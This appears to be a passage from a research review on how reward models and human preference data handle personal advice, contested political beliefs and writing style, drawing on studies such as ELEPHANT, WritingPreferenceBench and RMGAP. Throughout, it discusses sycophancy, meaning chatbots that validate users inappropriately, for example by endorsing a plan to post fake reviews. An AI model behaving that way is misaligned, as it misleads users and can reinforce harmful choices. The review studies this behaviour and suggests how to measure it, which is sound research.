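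The gaps in HH-RLHF are much larger. Preferred replies accept the user's framing 19 points more often than rejected ones in the helpfulness half, and 18 points less often in the harmlessness half, probably because many of the preferred replies in that half are refusals. The two gaps cancel, so the pooled data show no difference. Accepting the framing is usually right when someone asks how to bake bread, and a reward model trained on the helpfulness pairs could learn to favour any reply that answers the question as asked. It would then score replies badly when a man asks how to stop his girlfriend seeing her friends. The model could still learn this rule if advice were removed from the training data, because questions like the one about bread would remain.

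### When agreement is warranted

*ELEPHANT*'s measures of preference data don't depend on whether the user is right. "Your anger makes sense" counts as validation whether the user has been cheated or is planning to cheat someone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that assesses the user's claims before the reply.

The grader, a prompted language model, labels each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It treats unverifiable claims, such as "My boss yelled at me today", as grounded in real events unless they show signs of distorted thinking, like a belief that large groups are plotting against the user. It also records how open the user seems to correction and how much harm a mistake could do.

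It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Failing to challenge a claim that needs correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

In one of the paper's examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant now plans to wreck the landlord's ratings with fake reviews from several accounts. A good reply can call the daughter's illness awful and the anger reasonable, as long as it also explains that fake reviews are different from an honest warning. A reply that offers the same sympathy but treats the plan as just sharing what happened counts as inappropriate agreement.

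The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 replies. In the other 24, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority didn't, so it probably overstates the problem somewhat.

The next table gives the validation margin, in percentage points, for three kinds of claim. A positive figure means people more often preferred the more validating reply.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
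|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the margin favouring agreement is 3.4 points for invalid moral and interpersonal claims and about four times that for valid factual claims. About 92% of the graded HH-RLHF conversations include factual claims, while 13% include moral or interpersonal ones. A developer who removed the conversations with moral or interpersonal claims would therefore keep most of the pairs that reward agreement. In Chatbot Arena, removing such conversations would remove some of the strongest pressure towards agreement, but the 14-point margin for valid factual claims would mostly remain.

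This would be harmful if a reward model learned from valid claims to favour agreement in general, rather than only agreement with users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they audited the labels without training a reward model on them.

People don't always prefer agreement. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, they preferred the less validating reply by 3.5 points. Some of the overall preference for agreement may be a dislike of undeserved criticism. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was 2.0 points more likely than its rival to be the only one that agreed inappropriately, but 4.1 points less likely to be the only one that pushed back inappropriately. A reward model that learned to penalise undeserved criticism would be useful, provided it didn't also penalise deserved criticism.

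The grader can assess only claims that have some reference answer, such as whether fake reviews are acceptable. Much personal advice, such as whether to move in with a partner, has no such answer, so these margins don't cover it.

### How people rate advice that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people rate advice that takes their side in a quarrel. In the first, 804 people each read one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined being the poster and read either GPT-4o's original reply or a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to say the poster was wrong.

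In the second experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot, GPT-4o, to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were with the agreeing chatbot than with the disagreeing one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

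| Question | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Would use the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

So people gave higher ratings to advice that left them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. A developer who removed advice conversations from the training data would remove ratings like these. OpenAI suspected that similar user feedback had made GPT-4o more agreeable.

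The effect on ratings is real but moderate. In the second experiment, the margin of error implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, then about 59% of the time, someone who talked to the agreeing chatbot would give a higher rating than someone who talked to the other one. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour the agreeing reply, though other differences between replies could easily outweigh that preference.

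The second experiment also lacks a neutral chatbot. It compared the flattering chatbot with one that condemned people's behaviour whatever they had done, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels. Participants might have rated a balanced chatbot as highly as the flattering one. The first experiment's comparison is fairer, since the two replies had a similar style and gave opposite verdicts on someone whom Reddit had judged to be wrong, but its participants were only imagining the quarrel.

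### Warmth, validation and deference

A person may prefer an agreeable reply because it is kind or because it takes their side. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) distinguish receptive replies, which show consideration of the user's view but can still disagree with it, from deferential replies, which change the verdict to match the user's.

One of the quarrels in *ELEPHANT* shows the difference. During an argument about birth control, a mother tells her daughter that she knows nothing and is "young and stupid". The mother then asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. Here are four invented replies:

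| Reply | Warm? | What it validates | Defers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you were wrong. Apologise to her." | No | Nothing | No |
| "That sounds like a painful argument, and of course you worry about her. But calling her stupid was wrong, and you should apologise." | Yes | Her worry | No |
| "That sounds like a painful argument, and of course you worry about her. You did nothing wrong." | Yes | Her worry and the insult | Yes |
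| "You did nothing wrong. She should listen to you." | No | The insult | Yes |

The warm reply that tells her to apologise is probably the best of the four. *ELEPHANT*'s validation measure would probably count both warm replies as validating, because both acknowledge the mother's feelings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader would probably flag only the two replies that excuse the insult. A reward model that favoured warmth alone should score the two warm replies about the same, while one that favoured deference would score the one that excuses her higher.

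Isley and colleagues tested how far common measures of sycophancy pick up warmth. They took Reddit comments that blamed the poster and had a language model rewrite them to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for sycophancy on a combination of *ELEPHANT*'s three measures and a measure of positivity. Part of the lean towards agreement in the advice data could therefore be a preference for courteous replies.

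Two hundred people then compared original replies with receptive versions, all of which still blamed the poster. They rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. Participants who agreed that the poster was wrong also preferred the receptive versions. The participants were onlookers, though, and the person being blamed might care more about the verdict.

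For chatbot replies, the receptive versions scored only 0.13 points higher, presumably because the originals were already polite. In the imagined quarrels, changing the verdict moved the quality rating by 0.64 points. The designs are too different for an exact comparison, but the contrast matters because a reward model usually ranks several drafts from one chatbot. If all the drafts are polite, user ratings may depend more on whose side each one takes.

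### Would leaving advice out remove the preference?

Chatbots agree with users far more than the small gaps in preference data would suggest. In *ELEPHANT*, chatbots validated the user in 72% of replies to advice questions, compared with 22% for human advisers. To find where this agreement comes from, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training. The average *ELEPHANT* score rose by 27 to 35 points from the base model to the end of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example replies. Training on preferences then changed it by −2.4, +4.0 and −0.8 points. The base models already accepted the user's framing at a high rate.

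Removing advice ratings would therefore probably have left these chatbots almost as agreeable. Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because other chatbots already trained on preferences wrote much of the instruction data. Yang and colleagues tested only chatbots, not reward models. Developers often build reward models from instruction-tuned chatbots, so a reward model could start out with the same tendency, but a model that writes agreeable replies may not give them high scores.

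Another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues comes closer to showing that a preference for agreement carries over. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophantic replies. Claude Opus wrote a scoring rubric for each value without any mention of sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric still rewarded replies that "validate their views".

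An LLM judge then used each rubric to train a small Llama chatbot on general prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. On a separate set of messages written to elicit agreement, the trained chatbots agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 37.9% for a neutral rubric and 36.9% for rubrics that favoured the opposite values. So rewarding agreement on one set of prompts increased it on another, but only by two percentage points over the neutral rubric. Among rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The general prompts probably included some requests for advice, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when training has none.

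The quarrels in *ELEPHANT* could be used to test reward models themselves. The mother's question comes from a set of 1,591 quarrels, each told from both sides. The daughter wrote the original Reddit post, and GPT-4o retold it from the mother's point of view. Cheng and colleagues asked 11 chatbots for a verdict. On average, the chatbots told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 48% of quarrels.

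Researchers could test a reward model in the same way by scoring "You were in the wrong" and "You were not in the wrong" as replies to each side's account. Comparing the two scores within each account would cancel the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. If "You were not in the wrong" scored higher for both mother and daughter, the reward model would be favouring whoever was asking. Running the test on two reward models, one trained with advice conversations and one without, would show whether leaving those conversations out reduces this bias.

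## How do reward models score answers on contested beliefs?

Most people would give the same answer to a mother who asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter stupid, so a test can treat that answer as correct. But people disagree about whether abortion should be legal or whether the government should tax carbon, so a figure such as "70% accurate" means little on these questions unless we know whose preferences, or which norm, the scores should match.

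Studies of political bias also measure different things. On carbon taxes, researchers could compare a reward model's scores for two standalone statements, one for the tax and one against it. They could compare its scores for replies to a user who already has a view, such as a commuter who writes that the tax punishes people for driving to work. Or they could test whether its scores predict which reply a particular group, such as Chileans or Republicans, would choose. A reward model could do well on one test and badly on the others. Training a chatbot depends mostly on the scores for replies to users, which researchers seem to have tested least.

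### Choosing a standard

The usual standard is whatever the raters preferred. When raters split evenly, the answers get equal scores, whether the raters barely cared or each half detested the other half's choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that most disagreements between raters come from causes such as vague requests and differing tastes in style, not random error, and that standard reward models fail to account for them.

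One alternative, used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), is to train several reward models whose votes match the split among people. The paper also warns that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer is often safer than mirroring the population's views.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define neutrality by how much people on each side approve of a reply. They first exclude any reply that could gain approval from one side without losing any from the other. Of the remaining replies, the most neutral is the one with the most equal approval from the two sides. To test this definition, they asked 7,434 Americans to state their positions on divisive issues and rate chatbots' replies. The table gives average approval, from 0 to 1, across 20 issues.

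| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gives a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |

On 60% of issues, the balanced reply was the most neutral of the eight kinds tested. Balanced replies also do well under a simple average of all raters. By these figures, replies arguing the liberal or conservative side would average higher only if more than about 78% of raters were on that side. For GPT's milder default replies, the threshold is about 73%. So a reward model trained on a moderately lopsided group's ratings might still learn to favour balanced replies, provided that its training pairs include them. That would be less likely on abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for balanced replies than for replies on their side.

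Other standards would rank the same replies differently. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets a separate standard for each kind of prompt. If a user asks for the best case for gun control, the neutral reply makes that case, and refusing counts as a failure of neutrality. A question about what the government *should* do calls for a balanced reply. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses balance directly as a training reward. An LLM judge places each reply between a left-wing and a right-wing example, and also scores its helpfulness so that empty, noncommittal replies don't earn a high reward. The helpfulness score requires a genuine conclusion, so it might penalise replies that end by acknowledging tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement, the kind that did best with Stray and colleagues' participants.

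### Reading opinions from reward scores

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whose opinions seven open reward models match. The main data came from OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. It breaks down the answers by 12 traits, including age, income, religion and political party, which gives 60 groups. The study also used PRISM, whose participants come from many countries and fall into 60 groups based on nine traits.

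Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle then turned the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of answer a = e^r(a) / (sum of e^r(c) over all answers c)

With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For survey answers that run in order, such as from "very good" to "very bad", Elle measured how closely the shares matched those of human respondents as

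match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answers and W is the average number of steps along the scale that the shares would have to move to become identical. A perfect match is 1.

To see how this behaves, suppose that people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three answers. Here are three invented reward models:

| Scores for the three answers | Shares | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.86 |
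| 4, 2, 0 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 0.72 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.85 |

Doubling the scores lowers the match considerably, even though the ranking of the answers stays the same. A reward model with no preference does almost as well as the best one. On PRISM, where Elle used a different distance measure, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver reward model to 0.93 for a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model. That range may reflect how widely each model spreads its scores more than which opinions it favours.

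Elle therefore puts more weight on how each model ranks the groups, from best matched to worst. On OpinionQA, the best-matched groups included people who didn't identify with either main party or as independents, people with incomes below $30,000, and Southerners with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. The rankings were fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They were most consistent for income groups (0.91) and parties (0.83), and much less so for ethnic groups (0.30). On PRISM, the correlations for individual traits were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66.

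The method could partly explain the order of the groups. A reward model with fairly flat scores will match groups whose answers are evenly spread better than groups whose members mostly agree. People with extreme views probably agree with one another more than people outside the main parties do. Ranking the groups by how closely they match a completely flat distribution would show how much of the order this explains.

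Elle also had the models score a stereotyped sentence, its opposite and an irrelevant one, such as a sentence about a dog in a passage about a man from the Middle East. Three of the models chose each about equally often, so their scores for survey answers may not mean much either. Two others, UltraRM and LLM-Blender, favoured the stereotype.

Elle also tried to steer the models towards particular groups by adding a short self-description ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group as its answer. None of these reliably improved the match. The effects were small, and most models matched the target groups better without steering. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might respond better.

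### Left-leaning and right-leaning statements

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. One pair consists of a prediction that investment in clean energy will create jobs and a complaint that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money. All three models, which were trained on ordinary preference data, gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider for the larger models, but they also had different training data, so size may not be the cause.

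The researchers then trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They started from Pythia language models of three sizes and used four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini. The training pairs contained almost no politics and no human preferences between chatbot replies, so this experiment comes closest to testing a category missing from the training data. Left-leaning statements again scored higher on average than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

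Political content that had slipped into the datasets was an obvious possible explanation. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for political keywords, read the matches and removed the political ones before training. The removed examples made up about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others. A second search, in which GPT-3.5 checked 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found little political content.

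Writing style might also explain the lean. If "not" is common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a reward model could learn to score both lower. The researchers trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words, reasoning that it would show the same lean if wording were the cause. It showed that lean for the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini but not for the other three datasets. Wording may therefore explain one dataset's result, and the researchers couldn't explain the rest. Their check could also miss a difference in tone. In the clean energy pair, a reward model that favoured optimistic statements would appear to lean left.

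The lean varied a good deal by topic. The next table adds the study's estimate for each topic to its overall estimate for political lean. Positive figures mean that right-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the pattern within each column can be compared.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truthfulness-only reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
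| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Both kinds of model scored right-leaning statements on tax only slightly higher than left-leaning ones. On the death penalty, one kind scored right-leaning statements higher and the other scored left-leaning statements higher.

### Replies to questions about values

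In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whole replies instead of bare statements. They took 24 questions from PRISM, such as whether family is important, and had GPT-4o write replies that reflect opposite answers to an item in the World Values Survey. Two Skywork reward models and four LLM judges then chose between the replies.

When given no information about the user, all six models leaned secular. They mostly favoured replies that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority, but they differed on abortion and homosexuality. Overall, they fell in the quarter of the survey's map that combines secular values with self-expression. About 29% of the survey's 94,000 respondents fall there, compared with 41% in the quarter that combines traditional values with an emphasis on security. However, the models' positions are based on only ten survey items.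 In some pairs of replies, including ones about abortion, one reply takes a side and the other is more neutral, so a model that favoured neutral replies could appear to lean.

Unlike Elle, Ghate and colleagues found that describing the user helped. Given a full profile of about 200 statements about the user's values and four about their style preferences, the best model chose the right reply 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given those statements. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Someone's sex reveals little about their view of automation, but a statement that God isn't important in their life is a good guide to which reply about faith they would choose.

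The questions in *EVALUESTEER* are mostly neutral, whereas real users often reveal a view when they ask. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested how six language models respond to cues about the asker's politics. All six leaned left by default, but their answers moved to the right when the asker was a conservative Republican. Researchers could run the same test on a reward model by having it score the same two replies to a message, first with a liberal as the sender and then with a conservative. If the difference between the replies' scores changed, the reward model would be adjusting to the asker. That might be welcome if the replies differed in tone, but if they disagreed about a disputed fact, it would be the same deference that causes trouble in personal advice.

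Part of the secular lean may come from the replies that raters compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would choose a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. But if every candidate reply is secular, raters can't show a preference for a religious one.

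This seems to happen often. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely within each. But when they drew four replies from one language model in the usual way, the set included a reply with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers also tried to train chatbots towards each of four kinds of value. Chatbots trained on PRISM's original replies beat untrained ones little more often than chance, while those trained on the more diverse replies won about 70% to 90% of the time. These experiments didn't train scalar reward models, but such models learn from the same comparisons. A preference dataset could therefore have thousands of prompts about grief or religion and still lack the pairs of replies needed to learn what religious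 users want.

### Predicting choices in other countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a transfer gap for contested topics. The researchers tested two general reward models on choices made by PRISM participants in seven countries. They then trained each model further on pairs from one country at a time and tested it on the choices of other people from that country.

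| Reward model | Before training on the country's pairs | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 58.6% | 62.1% | 3.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 62.6% | 62.9% | 0.3 |

Changes in accuracy varied widely by country and model. For OpenAssistant, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 60.9% in Mexico but fell from 64.1% to 61.8% in South Africa. Tülu 3 gained only half a point in Mexico. The study also did not compare these models with ones trained on another country's pairs, so OpenAssistant's gain could come from adapting to PRISM's conversations rather than from learning national preferences.

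The low accuracies may reflect disagreement among people in the same country rather than poor reward models. If 65% of Mexicans would choose one reply and 35% the other, a model given only the user's country can predict at most 65% of their choices.

Oh and colleagues also developed a training method that focuses on pairs where the country's raters disagree with the general model, but gives less weight to the most extreme disagreements. On a separate set of national opinion surveys, it raised OpenAssistant's average match with people's answers from 83.0% to 89.7%. Australia's figure fell slightly, and the average covers only four countries, which the researchers chose partly because the method had worked well there on PRISM.

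### What a political lean could mean

A left-leaning average could be a fault in the scores, or it could follow from the evidence and labels the reward model learned from. If left-leaning statements about climate change agree with the science more often, a model trained on truthfulness should score them higher. But evidence alone doesn't explain why Fulay and colleagues' truthfulness-only models leaned only slightly left on climate and much further left on labour unions, where more of the dispute is about values.

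If most raters chose left-leaning replies, an accurate reward model would lean left too. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that later training moves models left. The three base models it tested were mostly near the political centre, while the chatbots built from them gave answers close to those of strong Democrats. Human preference labels can't fully explain the lean, though, because the truthfulness-only models were trained without them. Those models may have learned it from pretraining text, which *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* shows is a source of bias in other reward models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classifies 4.5% of documents in the Pile, the text used to pretrain Pythia, as left-leaning and 1.8% as right-leaning.

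Two experiments would help separate these explanations. To test the effect of evidence, researchers could pair false left-leaning claims with true right-leaning ones, and the reverse. If the scores depend on evidence, the true claim would score higher in both cases. To test the effect of labels, researchers could train the same base model twice on the same pairs, once with labels from liberals and once with labels from conservatives. Any political lean that both versions shared would have to come from something else, such as pretraining or the replies themselves.

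If 60% of raters choose the left-leaning reply, a reward model should score it only about 0.4 higher than the other reply, so a difference of 1.0 would exaggerate their preference. Each position would need several wordings, because *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 gave opposite responses about government assistance when two surveys framed the issue differently.

A reward model that passed all these tests could still fail a standard of balance, since it might perfectly reproduce one-sided labels. Researchers could test for balance directly with data from Stray and colleagues, who collected eight replies to each of 200 prompts and approval ratings from both sides of each issue. The test would be whether a reward model gives its highest scores to the replies that both sides accept.

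## Do the scores follow style or substance when the prompt is unfamiliar?

Nobody seems to have measured how much style affects a reward model's scores on kinds of conversation missing from its training data. A model that scores an optimistic statement about clean energy above a gloomy one about subsidies may be responding to the politics or to the tone. The counselling results are ambiguous in a similar way, because a model could gain points by favouring the prose style of whoever wrote the good replies. On ordinary prompts, length explains little of the variation in scores among one chatbot's drafts, but style can still lead a model to score the worse reply higher when the better one is unusually long or hesitant.

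### Separating style from content

To test whether scores follow style, researchers can change a reply's style, keep its content the same and see whether the score changes. They usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it tends to change other things too. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a rewrite that changes only one attribute is unattainable, and a language model can only approximate it.

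*RATE* (2024) offers a way to cancel some of these side effects by comparing two rewrites with each other. One of its examples tests whether a reward model penalises replies that start with a vowel. The original reply starts with a vowel, contains typos and scores −7.6. A language model rewrites it to start with a consonant but also fixes the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing these two replies would wrongly attribute the two-point difference to the vowel. The language model then rewrites its own version to start with a vowel again, and the score stays at −5.6. Since both rewrites are free of typos, comparing them shows that starting with a vowel doesn't lower the score.

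Researchers can also collect pairs of replies that already differ only in the quality of interest, or keep the replies fixed and change the request so that a different reply becomes the right one. Or they can leave the data unchanged and use regression to estimate how much length and formatting explain the raters' choices. Each of these approaches has been the basis of a large study.

### Creative writing with the errors removed

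In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), Shuangshuang Ying, Yunwen Li, Xingwei Qu and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench to test whether reward models can recognise good writing when neither reply contains an obvious error. Twenty language models responded to prompts for 51 kinds of writing, from fantasy stories to eulogies. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the texts because they contained serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the prompt.

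Trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. The table shows all seven reward models and two of the 14 LLM judges.

| Model | Role | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
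| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar reward model | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar reward model | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
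| OpenAI o3 | LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The scalar models average 52.7% and the LLM judges 53.9%, which the researchers call indistinguishable from guessing. Generative reward models can reach 81.8%. The researchers conclude that current training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors, and that judging creative quality may require reasoning before giving a verdict.

The 81.8% figure overstates the contrast, because it is the best generative model's score in its better language. The six generative scores average 64.6%, and RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B scores lower in English than the scalar RM-Mistral. Reasoning didn't reliably help the LLM judges either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work on creative writing in which reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy and trained scalar and generative models both beat prompted judges. Scalar models can evidently learn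 to judge creative writing from suitable examples, so their low scores here may be due more to their training data than to their design.

The results also seem to contain a copying error. AceMath and the larger Skywork model have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which is very unlikely for two unrelated models, so at least one of the rows is presumably wrong. Leaving out both raises the scalar average to 54.7%, so the error alone doesn't explain the poor result.

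RM-Mistral's 62.6% is almost nine standard errors above the 50% expected from chance, because guessing on 1,200 pairs has a standard error of 1.4 points. Even a score of 52.7% on all 1,800 pairs would be about two standard errors above chance. The scalar models are weak as a group, but at least one of them learned something relevant.

The swings between genres are less impressive than they look. The researchers stress that scalar models range from 18.2% to 81.8%, but both figures come from Chinese poetry. Nearly every score for Chinese poetry and Chinese scriptwriting is a multiple of one eleventh, so each genre probably has only 11 pairs, although the researchers report a minimum of 20. On 11 pairs, 18.2% is two right and 81.8% is nine right. A model that guessed at random would get two or fewer right, or nine or more, about once in 15 tries.

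Some of the variation is probably real. On English scriptwriting, which seems to have 23 pairs, 13 of the 14 LLM judges score below 50%, and three get only four pairs right. The judges may share a preference that the annotators lack. But they all judged the same 23 pairs, so a few odd labels would lower every score.

The most serious problem for a test of style is that the preferred texts are longer than the rejected ones. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of the difference, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. In Chinese, the averages are 1,874 and 1,458. The researchers nevertheless describe the pairs as matched for length, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) repeats the description when reusing 263 of them.

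A preference for long replies would probably raise a model's score on this benchmark, and a penalty for length would lower it. A preference for length could explain some of the best model's lead, and training against verbosity could explain some of the Skywork models' poor results. The researchers don't report how often the preferred text is the longer one, which would help settle much of this.

### When the request calls for a particular style

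RMGAP avoids this problem by making every reply the right one for some request. Zhou and Li varied the replies in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each of the four replies in a set, a language model wrote a request describing a situation that the reply would suit best, without naming the style. Each request also has two paraphrases, so each set has 12 prompts.

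A reward model that ranked the four replies in the same order every time would score 50% on pairs and 25% on best-of-four, so a fixed preference for long or formal replies can't raise its score. The table shows results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has the highest average accuracy on pairs. The last column gives how often the model ranked all four replies in the same order for all three wordings of a request.

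| Domain | Pairs | Best-of-four | Same order for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.1% | 56.1% | 61.2% |
| Writing | 67.7% | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Reasoning | 65.9% | 42.0% | 58.7% |
| Safety | 73.2% | 53.4% | 56.6% |
| Average | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

These accuracies imply a limit on how often the model adapts to the request. Take two replies, one terse and one chatty, along with the request that suits each. The model can get both comparisons right by switching its preference, get one right by preferring the same reply both times, or get both wrong by switching the wrong way. Averaging over all such cases gives

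share switched correctly − share switched wrongly = 2 × accuracy − 1

The best scalar model often keeps its preference when the request changes. At 70% accuracy, it switches correctly 40 percentage points more often than it switches the wrong way. If it never switches the wrong way, it switches correctly in 40% of cases and prefers the same reply under both requests in the other 60%. It switches correctly in only 35% of writing cases and 32% of reasoning cases.

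That preference may reflect quality rather than style, since seven different language models wrote the replies and one reply may be better than another for either request. The requests may also be ambiguous. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the data by hand, but they don't report how accurately people would match replies to requests, so the highest realistic score is unknown.

Rewording a request without changing its meaning altered the model's order of the four replies 42% of the time. Large LLM judges that ranked all four replies at once were much less stable. Qwen3-235B ranked 69.8% of pairs correctly and did better than the Skywork model on reasoning (70.6%), but it gave the same order for all three wordings only 16.3% of the time. Stability isn't always good, since a model that didn't use the request at all would be perfectly stable.

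RM-Mistral is the best scalar model on the English writing pairs, but it gets 50.0% of RMGAP's pairs right. One scalar model kept the same ranking only 0.6% of the time when the wording changed, and that model is probably RM-Mistral. If so, its RMGAP scores were close to random, perhaps because of a mistake in running it. A fixed preference for a certain kind of prose could also explain both results, but it would keep the rankings the same whatever the wording, and no scalar model kept its ranking more than 60.4% of the time.

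RMGAP's prompts come mostly from standard tests of chat, writing, maths, code and safety. Its safety prompts look dangerous but are harmless, and Zhou and Li removed every set of responses that included a refusal, so the 73% score on safety doesn't show how reward models score conversations about crises. The benchmark mainly measures how reward models handle a criterion shift on familiar kinds of prompt.

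### What fifteen million votes taught

Style might affect a reward model's scores less if the model is trained on far more data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They paired replies to the same question, treated the reply with more net votes as preferred, and trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs.

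Before the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on votes from one source at a time. The results are relevant to left-out categories because one source was StackExchange's maths forum alone.

| Source of the votes | Chatbot Arena votes | RMB | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
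| StackExchange, maths only | 62.9% | 75.0% | 83.3% |

Training only on maths lowered the score on RMB by 1.7 points and did not lower it on the Arena votes. The choice of forum mattered far more than the subject. Reddit users discuss their personal lives much more than mathematicians on StackExchange do, yet the Reddit model did worst on RMB. Voters on a maths forum probably reward clear, complete and relevant answers, and those preferences carry over to other subjects.

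A preference for length and formatting may carry over to unfamiliar prompts too. On StackExchange, longer replies tend to get more votes. Wang and colleagues also don't report separate scores for supportive conversation or personal advice, where preferences learned from a maths forum might make the scores least reliable.

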